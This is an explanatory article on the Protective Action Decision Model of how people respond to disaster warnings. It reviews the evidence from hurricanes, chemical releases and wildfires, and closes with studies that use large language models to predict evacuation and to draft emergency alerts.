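# The Protective Action Decision Model and warnings about AI

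## How does the model say people get from a warning to an action?

The Protective Action Decision Model (PADM) describes how people come to protect themselves from a danger such as a flood, a hurricane or a toxic leak. The process begins when someone notices a sign of the danger or receives a warning, and ends with what that person does, which may be to leave, take shelter, look for more information or carry on as before. Researchers have used the model to design public information campaigns, forecast evacuation traffic and study why some households prepare for an earthquake years ahead while their neighbours do not.

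The model was developed by Michael Lindell, a psychologist who taught for many years at Texas A&M University, and Ronald Perry of Arizona State University's School of Public Affairs. They have worked together since the 1970s, according to Lindell's curriculum vitae, and much of their early work concerned evacuation and the 1980 eruptions of Mount St. Helens. The model's name was in print by 1984, in the title of an article that Lindell wrote with Peter Houts and others on the evacuation around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Two books followed, *Behavioral Foundations of Community Emergency Planning* (1992) and *Communicating Environmental Risk in Multiethnic Communities* (2004). *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) revised the model to account for newer studies. The model combines decades of field research on disasters with what psychologists know about persuasion,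 social influence and decision making, though some of its parts have better support than others.

In the 2004 version of the model, a person moves straight from understanding a warning to deciding what to do about it. The textbook that Lindell and Perry wrote with Carla Prater for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, now hosted by LibreTexts, follows this version. The 2012 revision adds a stage between understanding and deciding, consisting of the person's beliefs about the threat, the possible actions, and the people and organisations involved.

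### From a cue to a decision

In an invented example, Dana lives with her husband, her twelve-year-old son Leo and her father, who walks with a stick. One weekday evening, Leo is at football practice and Dana's husband is at work with the family's only car when a tank car at a rail yard half a mile away starts to leak ammonia. At 6:10 Dana gets an alert on her phone: "Chemical release at rail yard. Take protective action."

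The alert is a warning, a message that passes from a source through some channel to a receiver. Dana might also have learned of the leak from an environmental cue, such as the smell of the gas, or from a social cue, such as neighbours packing their cars. A tornado's funnel cloud and roar are easy to recognize. The sea drawing back before a tsunami is harder to interpret, and some coastal residents have walked out to collect the stranded fish. Radiation and some toxic gases give no cue at all, so people near them depend entirely on warnings. Channels also differ in how much they convey, and a siren reaches a whole town quickly but carries almost no information. Because neighbours, relatives and reporters pass warnings on, one household may hear several conflicting versions while another hears nothing.

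People must receive information, pay attention to it and understand it before they can decide what to do. These three predecisional processes are largely automatic, and each can fail. Exposure failed in Saragosa, Texas, when an English-language radio station broadcast tornado warnings to a town that listened to Spanish-language stations. Attention depends on what people expect, what else occupies them and how hard the message is to ignore. Comprehension fails when officials use jargon, such as "millirem" and "oxidizer", two examples Lindell and Perry give. Dana's phone is switched on and loud, so she reads the alert at once. She understands "chemical release" but has to guess at "protective action", which is an emergency management term.

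What she has read now calls up three kinds of belief, the core perceptions that the 2012 revision added.

Threat perception covers what people expect the hazard to do to them (death, injury, property damage, disruption of work and school) and how often they think about it, which Lindell and Perry call the hazard's intrusiveness. Protective action perception covers what people believe about each possible action: how well it protects people and property, whether it is useful for anything else, and how much money, time, effort, skill and cooperation from others it requires. Lindell and Perry include these beliefs because attitude research had found that people's feelings about an object, such as earthquakes, predict their behaviour less well than their feelings about an act, such as strapping down the water heater. Stakeholder perception covers what people believe about authorities, experts,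 media, firms and peers, such as whether the fire department knows what it is talking about, whether it tells the whole truth, and whose job it is to keep their family safe.

She brings these beliefs to the decision stages. The table lists each stage, the question a person asks there (slightly shortened), and what a satisfactory answer produces. The last three rows are the steps of an information search, which a person enters from any of the first five stages when they lack an answer.

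| Stage | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat here? | Belief in the threat |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Motivation to act |
| Protective action search | What can I do? | A set of possible actions |
| Protective action assessment | Which action is best? | A plan |
| Protective action implementation | Must I do it now? | The response itself |
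| Information needs assessment | What do I need to know? | A definite question |
| Communication action assessment | Where and how can I find out? | A plan for the search |
| Communication action implementation | Do I need to know now? | The information |

People tend to keep treating their surroundings as normal despite evidence that they are not, so the first question is a real obstacle. If Dana took the alert for a test, she would go back to cooking. Instead, she opens the back door, smells something sharp, and believes the alert.

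In risk assessment, Dana considers whether her own household is at risk. People can think a disaster is likely but unlikely to harm them. The LibreTexts textbook gives the example of residents who expect a chemical plant to contaminate the groundwater but live upstream of the plant. People who decide they are not at risk usually monitor the situation. Dana thinks of her father's lungs and decides that her household is at risk.

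She gets ideas for what to do from memory and from what she can see. School fire drills taught her to get out, and she half remembers a leaflet about closing windows. Across the street, two families are loading their cars. Carrying on as normal is also an option, because people always know they can do that, even when officials mention only one action.

Dana then has to choose between evacuating and staying indoors, which is hard in a gas release. In research that Lindell and Perry published in 1992, people rated evacuation as better protection than staying indoors, but also as requiring more time, effort, skill and money. Sheltering indoors can cut exposure to a toxic gas to safe levels, and it takes little more than shutting off the sources of outside air, but few people other than experts know this. Dana doesn't know it either, and the alert didn't tell her whether to stay or go.

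### Searching for what is missing

So she leaves the main sequence to find out whether she should stay or go. She calls the fire department first, but the line is busy. This is common in disasters, when telephone circuits overload and emergency staff are busy with other calls. People who cannot reach the authorities turn to the media and to each other, and they turn to friends and relatives especially for advice on what to do. Dana's sister tells her to get out. The man next door has heard that everyone should stay in. She doesn't fully trust either answer, so she turns on the local radio and waits. At 6:31 the presenter reads out an instruction from the fire chief to stay indoors and close everything.

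Dana's search has succeeded, so she returns to the stage where she left off. She now has a plan and must decide whether to carry it out immediately. She still wants to fetch Leo, and it takes another call to learn that his coach is keeping the team in a school gym across the river, well away from the gas. By 6:36 she has shut the windows and the chimney damper and turned off the air conditioning. If the first alert had included the chief's instruction, she might have finished by 6:15. The family and the times are invented, but the example follows the mechanism Lindell and Perry describe, in which ambiguity leads people to search for information, the search takes time, and the cycle can repeat until it is too late for them to finish protecting themselves.

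Before people act on a warning, they seek confirmation, talk it over with others, and pass it on. Disaster researchers call this milling. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public alerts, treats milling as ordinary human behaviour that occurs whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. Better messages can shorten it but won't eliminate it. The review names two other causes of delay, both of which occur in Dana's evening. Families want to be together before they act, and practical preparation takes time. Mental and logistical preparation can overlap, since one member of a household may be phoning people for news while another packs. That makes departure times harder to predict than the decision to leave.

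After people decide what to do, situational impediments can stop them from doing it, and situational facilitators can lead them to do something they had not planned. If the fire chief had ordered an evacuation, Dana's lack of a car would have been an impediment, and a city bus at the end of the street would have been a facilitator. Other common impediments are a physical disability, the lack of a safe destination or route, and the absence of a family member. People may end up taking protective action, searching for more information, or trying to manage their own distress, which psychologists call emotion-focused coping.

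The last element is a feedback loop. Dana keeps the radio on for an all-clear and texts the neighbours who were packing. Her text is a new warning to them, so it starts the process again. This loop is very common in sudden disasters, because people check what they have heard with a different source through a different channel.

### Skipped stages and the rarity of panic

Lindell and Perry present the sequence as typical and expect few people to follow every step in order. A source with enough credibility or power can get people to act without asking any of the intermediate questions. If a fire officer Dana had known for twenty years had knocked at 6:10 and told her to shut the windows and stay in, she might well have done so without asking what was leaking or whether leaving would be safer, because she trusted the officer. Lindell and Perry compare this with a distinction in persuasion research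 between people who weigh an argument and people who go by who is making it. According to the LibreTexts textbook, people in contemporary American society are quite unlikely to obey an evacuation order without question. Most officials therefore have to answer the questions, and each one they neglect adds to the ambiguity that leads people to search for more information.

Lindell and Perry hold that panic is rare, and that people who respond badly to a disaster usually do so because they have inadequate information, not because their thinking is faulty. Officials have sometimes feared that full information would cause panic. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 fits Lindell and Perry's view. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, note that more than ten times as many people left the area as officials had advised to leave. This might look like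 panic from outside, but 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason for leaving.

According to the textbook, panic is still possible in one situation. A person who accepts that the danger is real but finds no acceptable way to escape it may fall into denial or intense fear. But decades of studies have found very few cases. If that is right, withholding details to keep the public calm does more harm than good. It adds to the confusion, and as Mileti and Peek point out, people who suspect they are not hearing the whole truth may stop believing the source altogether.

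### When there is no deadline

These stages describe an emergency, when the danger is close and the whole sequence may take minutes. Lindell and Perry apply the same stages to the long period beforehand, when people decide whether to adopt a hazard adjustment, such as buying flood insurance or bolting a house to its foundation. Communication in that period is called a hazard awareness programme, and it is harder than warning people in an emergency.

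People have difficulty with the fifth question, whether they must act now. Protection takes resources that they would rather use for something else, so they put it off until the threat seems close enough to justify the disruption. Even when a hurricane is on the way, households wait because leaving costs money, an average of $262 per household in the evacuation for Hurricane Lili, and because they assume traffic will be normal. They estimate quite well how long it takes to pack and shutter the windows, but they badly underestimate the drive, which can grow from two hours to twenty with ten times the normal traffic.

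A hurricane has an approximate arrival time, but an earthquake forecast may give only a 67% chance of a damaging shock within thirty years, which sets no date by which to strap down the bookcase. Lindell and Perry argue that without a deadline people also stop looking for answers and passively monitor the situation until a threat is imminent or, with earthquakes, until the disaster has happened. The leaflet that Dana half remembered came two years before the leak. It described the chemicals that pass through the rail yard, with advice to residents to learn how to seal a room, and she agreed with it but put it in a drawer.

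Beliefs about who is responsible for protection also affect whether people act. Researchers once attributed low rates of earthquake preparation to residents' belief that coping with earthquakes was mainly the federal government's job. Later surveys found that people now saw preparation as their own responsibility. People who hold this view tend to prepare more.

According to the LibreTexts textbook, a warning gradually becomes a hazard awareness message as the time between the message and the expected impact grows, and people respond to it accordingly.

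### Protection motivation theory and the Warning Response Model

Studies of preparedness often use the PADM alongside protection motivation theory, which comes from health psychology. According to that theory, people protect themselves when they judge a threat to be serious and likely and believe they can deal with it. Believing they can deal with it means believing both that an action works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). The PADM has a close counterpart to response efficacy that also covers whether an action protects property and is useful for other purposes.

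Protection motivation theory includes self-efficacy, which is a characteristic of a person, while the PADM uses characteristics of the action instead. A researcher who follows protection motivation theory would ask Dana whether she feels able to seal her house. One who follows the PADM would ask how much time, skill, money and help she thinks sealing it takes, and then ask the same about leaving.

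Lindell and Perry see a practical advantage in their version. A planner who knows how residents rate each action can find and correct mistaken beliefs, such as that a closed house gives no protection from gas, and start a campaign with the actions people are most likely to adopt. They grant that self-efficacy may be more useful where only one action is available, as when someone has to lose weight, but comparing actions is more informative for a planner where people can choose among several.

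The Warning Response Model can be confused with the PADM because both are sequences. In the Warning Response Model, people hear a warning, understand it, believe it, recognize that it applies to them, decide what to do and then do it. The model focuses mainly on the message. It includes Mileti and Peek's list of the five things a complete warning must contain, which the PADM covers only in general terms.

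- The hazard, with an explanation of how it threatens people. Residents who know that a gas travels on the air can see why they should close the windows.
- The location, in terms that residents recognise, including who is not at risk. Otherwise people who are safe may leave too and block the roads.
- Guidance on what to do, in detail. Mileti and Peek remark that for some people "evacuate" may mean going as far as the front yard.
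- The time by which people should have acted.
- The source. People disagree about whom to believe, so a warning from a mix of officials, scientists and well-known organisations carries furthest.

Emergency managers still learn the same list. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, contrasts a four-word message about an approaching fire with a full one that gives the neighbourhood in danger, the highway to take and the road the fire has blocked.

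Dana's alert contained only a bare description of the hazard and a vague location. A complete version might have read: "Harlow County Fire Department. Ammonia is leaking at the Mill Street rail yard and can burn your lungs. If you live west of the river between First and Tenth Streets, get inside now, close every door, window and damper, and switch off the air conditioning. Do not drive away. Stay in until we send an all-clear, probably around 9 p.m. People east of the river are safe." Each sentence covers a question Dana tried to answer for herself during those twenty-six minutes, including the one about Leo.

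Sutton, Walpole and colleagues note in *Content Mapping* that a large majority of Wireless Emergency Alerts, the warnings US authorities send to mobile phones, leave out information from at least one of the five categories.

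## How well does the evidence support the model?

In their 2012 revision, Lindell and Perry judged that some parts of the model had extensive support, some had conflicting or counterintuitive findings, and others were "largely untested". One well-supported part is the link between believing in a threat and responding to it, which researchers have found in floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions, earthquakes, chemical spills and nuclear accidents. The evidence was much weaker for the model's prediction that people are less willing to take an action they think requires a lot of money, time or effort. The correlations were generally in the predicted direction, but they were small and nonsignificant.

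Researchers had also been better at predicting whether households would evacuate than when. Planners need to know the timing because roads jam if too many cars leave at once. Neural networks and other statistical methods had predicted it with only modest success, and Lindell and Perry knew of no research on how long people take to prepare mentally. Preparation times for the Mount St. Helens eruption differed noticeably from those for Hurricane Lili, so figures from one disaster may not apply to another.

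### Complete and partial mediation

The model arranges many of its variables in causal chains. In one, living close to a hazard leads to experience of it, experience raises the harm people expect, and expecting harm leads them to protect themselves. Lindell and Perry predicted that each variable would affect later ones only through the next one in the chain, which statisticians call complete mediation.

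Suppose two households expect the same harm from a hurricane, but one lives on the beach and the other ten miles inland. Under complete mediation, they are equally likely to leave, because distance matters only through the harm people expect. If the beach household is more likely to leave, mediation is partial, and distance also affects the decision in some other way. Most studies could not check this because they used one equation to predict one outcome. The few that did check found partial mediation where the model predicted complete mediation.

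In *Stakeholder's response to COVID-19 using Protective Action Decision Model*, Maghelal, Lindell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 329 staff and students at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia between May and July 2020. They asked how well six precautions against COVID-19 worked, how far people had taken each one, and what they thought of six sources of information. People with a higher opinion of the health ministry took more precautions. Other things being equal, a rise of one standard deviation in opinion of the ministry went with a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in precautions (the standardised coefficient).

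The researchers then added belief in the precautions' effectiveness to the equation, and the ministry's coefficient fell from 0.28 to −0.08, which is not significant. Opinion of the ministry predicted this belief with a coefficient of 0.54, and the belief predicted action with a coefficient of 0.66. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.36, and adding the direct effect of −0.08 gives the original 0.28. This pattern is called complete mediation, meaning that the ministry's influence on action ran through belief in effectiveness. The news media and family kept significant coefficients of 0.20 and 0.14 after the same step, so part of their influence did not depend on that belief.

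Adding belief in effectiveness also let the equation explain 43% of the variation in behaviour, up from 18%. But the survey measured everything at once, so people may have come to believe in precautions because they were already taking them. It also did not measure threat perception, so it cannot show whether belief in a precaution matters more than fear of the disease.

*An Empirical Study on Hazardous Chemicals Risk of Urban Residents in China* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2021) reports a mixed result from 1,700 questionnaires in cities with large chemical plants. When the researchers analysed mass media, social media and face-to-face communication separately, information processing and threat perception mediated each channel's effect on decisions. When they analysed the channels in pairs, the mediation disappeared and the pairs affected decisions directly.

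### Evidence from hurricanes

Researchers have tested the model's variables most often in studies of hurricane evacuation. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of real hurricanes with 11 that asked people about imaginary ones. These factors had consistently significant effects on evacuation: official warnings, living in a mobile home or a risk area, seeing storm conditions, seeing what other people were doing, and expecting severe personal harm. Demographic characteristics had weaker effects.

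A dissertation by Huang (2014), *Households’ Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, contains an earlier version of this analysis. It covers 35 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of hypothetical ones. The table gives some of its average correlations with leaving or intending to leave. By the usual convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Predictor | Real hurricanes | Hypothetical hurricanes |
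|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Seeing friends or neighbours leave | 0.32 | no studies |
| Expected deaths or injuries | 0.22 | no studies |
| Expected storm surge damage | 0.22 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Living in a risk area | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Seeing storm conditions | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Expected wind damage | 0.14 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Storm intensity | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Expected cost of evacuating | 0.08 (not significant) | no studies |
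| Expected traffic jams | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Earlier unnecessary evacuation | −0.06 (not significant) | no studies |

Official warnings and other people's departures correlate more strongly with the decision to leave than any kind of expected harm does. This suggests that mediation is not complete, because if they affected the decision only through one kind of expected harm, that kind would correlate with the decision at least as strongly as they do. This is only weak evidence, since the averages come from different sets of studies and people expect several kinds of harm at once. But Huang also tested mediation directly, using surveys of households that had faced Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. Official warnings and living in a risk area still affected the decision to leave after the analysis accounted for expected harm.

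Huang's explanation is that some people follow an official warning without working out what the storm would do to them. Lindell and Perry had suggested the same explanation for earlier failures of complete mediation, though they also thought the studies might have left out relevant variables. If Huang is right, a warning from a source people trust can work even when it barely changes how much harm they expect.

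Lindell and Perry thought the early studies might have found weak results for costs because most of the actions they covered required few resources. Evacuation requires a lot, yet in the hurricane studies, people who expected high costs or heavy traffic were no less likely to leave. Only two studies had measured expected costs, though, and four had measured expected traffic in real hurricanes. In the Katrina and Rita surveys, expected impediments to evacuation were among the most direct predictors of the decision. It is still unclear how much perceived costs matter.

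### Threat perception against belief in the action

Expected harm predicts evacuation from hurricanes fairly reliably, but perceived threat did not predict whether residents of a town with petrochemical plants intended to shelter indoors from a chemical release. Heath, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness*, used telephone surveys of 400 residents in each of 1995, 1998, 2002 and 2012. Residents' views of protective actions and of stakeholder norms (what others around them expect) did predict their intention to shelter. Their opinion of Wally Wise Guy, a character who promoted sheltering in local campaigns, was also associated with that intention.

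One plausible reason is that fear makes people want to act but doesn't determine which action they choose. A frightened resident may prefer to drive away, especially since people tend to rate evacuation as better protection than staying indoors. To stay inside during a gas leak, residents have to believe that a closed house will protect them, which was the focus of Wally's campaign.

A Swedish survey gave the opposite ranking. Rasmussen and Wikström (2022), in *Returning Home after Decontamination?*, asked 2,291 adults to imagine that fallout from a nuclear accident had reached their neighbourhood and that the authorities had cleaned it up. More than half said they were unlikely to return to a home that had been declared safe. Worry about radioactive substances in the home was the strongest predictor. People who would worry to a very large extent had 152 times the odds of giving a more reluctant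 answer than people who would hardly worry at all. Belief that decontamination works came next. People with the strongest belief had 75 times the odds of giving an answer more in favour of returning than people with the weakest. The odds ratio was 16 for willingness to take the authorities' view into account and 12 for ties to the area through work.

These ratios are very large partly because the questions are so similar. Someone who says they would worry a great deal about radiation in their house has nearly answered whether they would live there. For another question in the same survey, about how threatening fallout in the neighbourhood would be, the highest ratio was only 2.4. So the apparent importance of threat perception depends heavily on how the question is worded.

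The same problem affects research on real emergencies. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) reviewed studies of evacuation, including several of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. In a survey of 1,444 people who had been in the towers, those who thought the situation was serious had 3.78 times the odds of leaving with less delay. A study of 803 occupants found that perceived risk had no direct effect on delay, but it measured perceived risk by asking occupants whether they had believed that other people were in danger of being killed.

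*What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, an article that PreventionWeb summarises, found that the best predictors of people's intention to leave in a hypothetical hurricane were the beliefs that evacuating reduces harm and that they could get hurt by staying.

### Air-quality sensors in wildfires

Most of this research concerns warnings and cues that have existed for decades. *How IoT Enables the Protective Action Decision Model* (Clark and Bashar, 2026) examines a newer source of information, cheap sensors (about $250 each) that measure fine smoke particles and post the readings online. Many households have installed one. Official monitors are more accurate, but their readings are usually averages over six to twelve hours, which is slow for a moving fire.

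The researchers analysed 1,200 responses from Oregon residents about the severe wildfires of 2020. About 28% had looked at one of two websites that show sensor readings. Compared with people who had not, they had 2.57 times the odds of filtering their indoor air, 2.59 times the odds of wearing a protective mask indoors and 1.51 times the odds of wearing one outdoors. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they left town, but fewer than 2% of respondents had left because of smoke, so the survey could hardly have detected a difference.

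Clark and Bashar treat a sensor reading as an environmental cue that lets people detect what their senses miss. The reading could equally count as a message, since it reaches people through a website and they have to trust whoever runs the sensor. The survey also does not show that the readings caused the precautions, because people already worried about smoke may have been more likely both to check the websites and to wear masks. One of the websites also displays data from official monitors, so the results do not isolate the effect of the cheap sensors. Having more sensors nearby made no significant difference to what people did.

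Clark and Bashar cite a study by Terpstra and Lindell that, like the earlier ones, found no significant negative correlation between the resources an action requires and the intention to prepare. But in the survey, Oregon residents who rarely had enough money for their bills had 0.30 times the odds of using an air filter compared with those who always had enough. Cost may matter more as a practical obstacle than as a belief about the action.

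### False alarms and repeated warnings

About 70% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no confirmed tornado follows. Forecasters worry that people will stop responding. The model supports this worry, since repeated errors could make people doubt the forecasters' expertise or decide that the next threat is not real.

The strongest evidence for the worry about false alarms comes from deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different proportions of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that proportion raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, other things being equal. False alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties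 by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

Surveys of residents have not found the same effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor the number of tornado warnings predicted whether people in the southeastern United States took protective action. Residents did not know how often their local warnings were wrong, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

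The hurricane evidence falls in between. Four of the five studies in Huang's analysis found that people who had once evacuated unnecessarily were less likely to leave the next time, but the average effect was close to zero. For a 2025 master's thesis, *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, Fields showed 347 people three simulated tornado warnings each. They reported little fatigue, and those who reported more of it trusted forecasters more. However, three simulated warnings are a poor test of the fatigue that years of real ones might cause.

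If people do not know how often warnings are wrong, false alarms are unlikely to change their behaviour through a conscious loss of trust. But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, while Lim and colleagues relied on self-reports, so the surveys do not refute the casualty finding. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways the casualty analysis did not account for. For now, the evidence does not justify withholding warnings for fear that people will tire of them, but it gives forecasters a reason to reduce false alarms where they can without missing tornadoes.

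### Do intentions predict behaviour?

Several of these studies asked people what they would do, but people may act differently in a real disaster. Huang and colleagues compared the effects of 17 variables in real and hypothetical hurricanes and found similar effects for 10 of them. They concluded that researchers could use laboratory and internet experiments to study how people process warnings.

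The dissertation's figures include important exceptions, however. Official warnings correlated less than half as strongly with evacuation in hypothetical hurricanes as in real ones, while storm intensity correlated more than four times as strongly. Someone testing a warning on people who are in no danger could therefore underestimate the effect of an official order and overestimate the effect of describing a powerful storm. Even where the correlations match, the number of people who leave could be quite different, because correlations only show which people are more likely to leave.

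Rasmussen and Wikström acknowledge that a hypothetical scenario is not the strongest evidence, but argue that countries that have not had a major nuclear accident still need to plan for one. They also note that their findings differ from studies of Fukushima, which found that decontamination had only a weak effect on whether people returned. Their Swedish respondents may have underestimated the restrictions they would have to live with.

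A better approach is to question the same people before and after a disaster. Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues did this for Hurricane Irma. They questioned over 1,600 people in Florida in the 60 hours before the storm arrived, and again four to six weeks afterwards. In their initial analyses, perceived risk was the strongest predictor of evacuation.

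### Is the model too broad to refute?

The model has so many variables that almost any result can seem to support it. Heath and colleagues found that threat perception did not predict sheltering, and said their results supported the model, with some refinement. Rasmussen and Wikström found that threat perception was the strongest predictor, and reported strong support for the model.

Researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they classify the perceptions in the model. Lindell and Perry treat trust in a source as a stakeholder perception, but Rasmussen and Wikström classified trust in the authorities' information as a protective action perception. They concede that studies apply the model in different ways and rarely test all of it, but argue that it gains credibility when its assumptions hold up under different designs and in new settings. That is reasonable only if the studies could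 have produced a result that counted against the model.

Some parts of the model make definite predictions that can fail such a test. The prediction of complete mediation has mostly failed, and the evidence for the prediction that costs discourage action is weak. Huang wrote that some of the Katrina and Rita results conflicted with the version of the model he tested and might require changes to it if other researchers replicated them.

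It is less clear whether the full model predicts behaviour better than something simpler. Lindell and Perry doubted whether their three kinds of belief explain enough of the variation in long-term preparation, and suggested that a single question about concern might work better for people with only vague ideas about a hazard. In a demanding test, researchers would specify in advance which beliefs should predict which action, measure those beliefs before a disaster, and compare the model's predictions with those of a simple rule, such as that people leave when officials tell them to and their neighbours are going.

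## What happens when AI predicts, writes or explains disaster warnings?

Researchers can test whether the Protective Action Decision Model predicts behaviour by building it into a forecasting system and checking whether the forecasts improve. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for wildfires in *From Perceptions to Decisions*, using a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write, summarise and answer questions. Their system, FLARE, uses a resident's survey answers to predict whether that resident evacuated.

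### Predicting who will leave a wildfire

Researchers had already turned part of the PADM into equations, usually with a hybrid choice model, which estimates people's beliefs from their survey answers and uses those beliefs to predict the decision. FLARE takes two threat perception beliefs from that work: expected harm to people (injury or death) and expected damage to property (the home or the neighbourhood). The system then works in five steps.

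1. A regression finds the survey questions that best predict each belief, and FLARE drops the rest. Two kinds of harm to people and two kinds of damage to property give four combinations, which the researchers call reasoning patterns.
2. For each resident in the training data, the LLM tries all four patterns several times. A classifier learns which pattern works best for which residents, so that it can choose one for someone new.
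3. The LLM writes a short account of what the resident probably expected the fire to do, and scores each belief from 1 to 5. It also sees the two most similar earlier accounts with their scores, which keeps the scoring consistent.
4. The LLM combines these beliefs with facts about the situation, such as whether the resident's area was under an evacuation order, and reasons its way to a yes or a no.
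5. Whenever the LLM gets a training case wrong, FLARE stores the reasoning, the right answer and the LLM's own explanation of the mistake. When a similar case comes up, the LLM sees those notes.

The data came from surveys after the 2018 Carr Fire and 2019 Kincade Fire in California, and the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado. Chen and colleagues trained the system on 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest. The table below includes two standard statistical methods, logistic regression and random forests, which do not use the beliefs in the PADM as a separate step.

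| Method | Correct predictions | Share of people who stayed that it identified |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE with Claude 3.5 | 89.5% | 75% |
| FLARE with GPT-4o | 81.6% | 96% |
| FLARE with o3-mini | 79.0% | 86% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.8% | 31% |
| Random forest | 73.5% | 55% |
| Hybrid choice model | 73.2% | 47% |
| Logistic regression | 69.7% | 54% |

About three-quarters of the people surveyed had evacuated, so predicting that everyone evacuated would have done about as well as the bottom four methods. The last column is therefore more informative than the first. People who stay may need a second warning or a rescue, and FLARE identified many more of them.

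FLARE also worked on a fire it had not been trained on. Trained on the Kincade Fire and tested on the Marshall Fire, FLARE with Claude 3.5 was right 87% of the time, against 59% for the hybrid choice model. Trained on the Marshall Fire and tested on the Kincade Fire, it was right 76.5% of the time. A random forest reached 80% by predicting that everyone would leave, so it identified none of the people who stayed, while FLARE identified 87% of them.

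When Chen and colleagues removed the PADM beliefs from the GPT-4o version, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.8%, a loss of about ten correct predictions in a test set of roughly 200 people. This supports the PADM somewhat, but only for threat perception. The surveys did not ask whether people knew of a shelter or another route, so the comparison provides little evidence about protective action perception. The LLM also tended to give middling scores to people whose fear was extreme, and extreme fear often makes people leave. Residents answered the surveys between about five months and more than a year after the fire, so some may have remembered their fears in a way that fitted what they had done.

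FLARE predicts only whether people leave, while traffic planners also need to know when. In *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior*, Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap with simulated residents, each controlled by an LLM and given its own levels of PADM traits such as risk perception and trust in alerts. They tested the simulation with two residents and a fire that did not spread. The cautious resident kept further from the fire than the bold one, so the traits work as designed, but this is not yet evidence about real people.

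### Why forecasts fail in a new place

Qian and Dong (2026), in *PASM*, found that applying a forecasting model to a new state can be harder than applying it to a new wildfire. They used a survey of 822 people in Texas, Florida and Georgia after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Models trained on Florida responses worked nearly as well in Texas but much worse in Georgia. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, XGBoost, a widely used statistical method, fell from 0.73 in Florida to 0.33 in Georgia, and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI LLM, fell from 0.74 to 0.57. For many combinations of factors such as age, income and risk perception, the estimated chance of evacuating was 30 to 45 percentage points higher in Georgia than in the other states.

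Qian and Dong tested whether the PADM's structure would help, using a simplified version with two stages. The first predicted risk perception from cues, and the second predicted the decision from risk perception. They gave the second stage the risk perception that each person had reported, so that errors from the first stage couldn't affect it. XGBoost's score in Georgia rose only to 0.35 and GPT-5-mini's to 0.63. People who perceived the same risk apparently decided differently in different states.

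This agrees with the hurricane research in which official warnings and location affected evacuation even after the analysis accounted for expected harm. The result is evidence against forecasting evacuation from threat perception alone. It is weaker evidence against the full PADM, because practical obstacles and people's beliefs about actions and authorities could also differ between Georgia and Florida.

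Qian and Dong's own system, PASM, sorts households into groups with similar characteristics and uses an LLM to help search for short formulas that fit each group's decisions, rather than starting from the PADM. A small neural network then learns from 100 Georgia responses how much weight to give each formula for a particular household. For the youngest group, the formula adds together the number of times the person was asked to leave and the share of people in the same ZIP code who left. Another formula, used for five of the ten groups, compares that share with the person's age.

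The search made no assumptions about psychology, but it still found a social cue, the share of a ZIP code that leaves. Social cues are one of the PADM's starting points. This one is hard for planners to use in advance because nobody knows the share until people have left.

PASM scored 0.61 in Georgia, against 0.40 for XGBoost and 0.43 for GPT-5-mini, but the test set was probably very small. All the single-run accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of 26 households, of which PASM would have predicted 20 correctly and XGBoost 18. The paper is also inconsistent about Georgia, giving an evacuation rate of 70% in one passage and describing staying as the dominant choice in another. The evidence that performance drops between states is stronger than the evidence that the proposed remedy works.

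### Can an LLM write a better alert?

Warnings written by human officials could be much better. Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, coded 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022. Only 8.5% contained all five parts of a complete warning. Source and time were missing most often. Alerts of up to 360 characters were more likely to be complete than those limited to 90, so lack of space explains some of the omissions.

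In *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (2025), Sutton, Olson and colleagues tested the Warning Lexicon, a set of standard contents with a procedure for assembling them into an alert. Participants read messages about blackouts, police incidents, infectious diseases, heavy snow or chemical releases. Those who read a Lexicon message understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to act than those who read an alert in the usual style, even when the usual-style alert was complete.

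Neither of these findings comes from research on the PADM. Olson and colleagues coded the alerts with the Warning Response Model, and feeling able to act is what protection motivation theory calls self-efficacy. In PADM terms, better understanding helps with the predecisional processes, and stronger belief helps people answer the first question, whether the threat is real. The experiment measured what people thought after reading a message, so we can only infer whether they would have acted sooner.

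LLMs seem well suited to filling in a standard structure under time pressure. In *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write more than 100,000 warnings for nearly 18,000 scenarios, from floods and tornadoes to armed attacks. They took most of the scenarios from archived US alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. They gave the model an expert panel's guidelines on tone and official advice on what to do in each kind of emergency.

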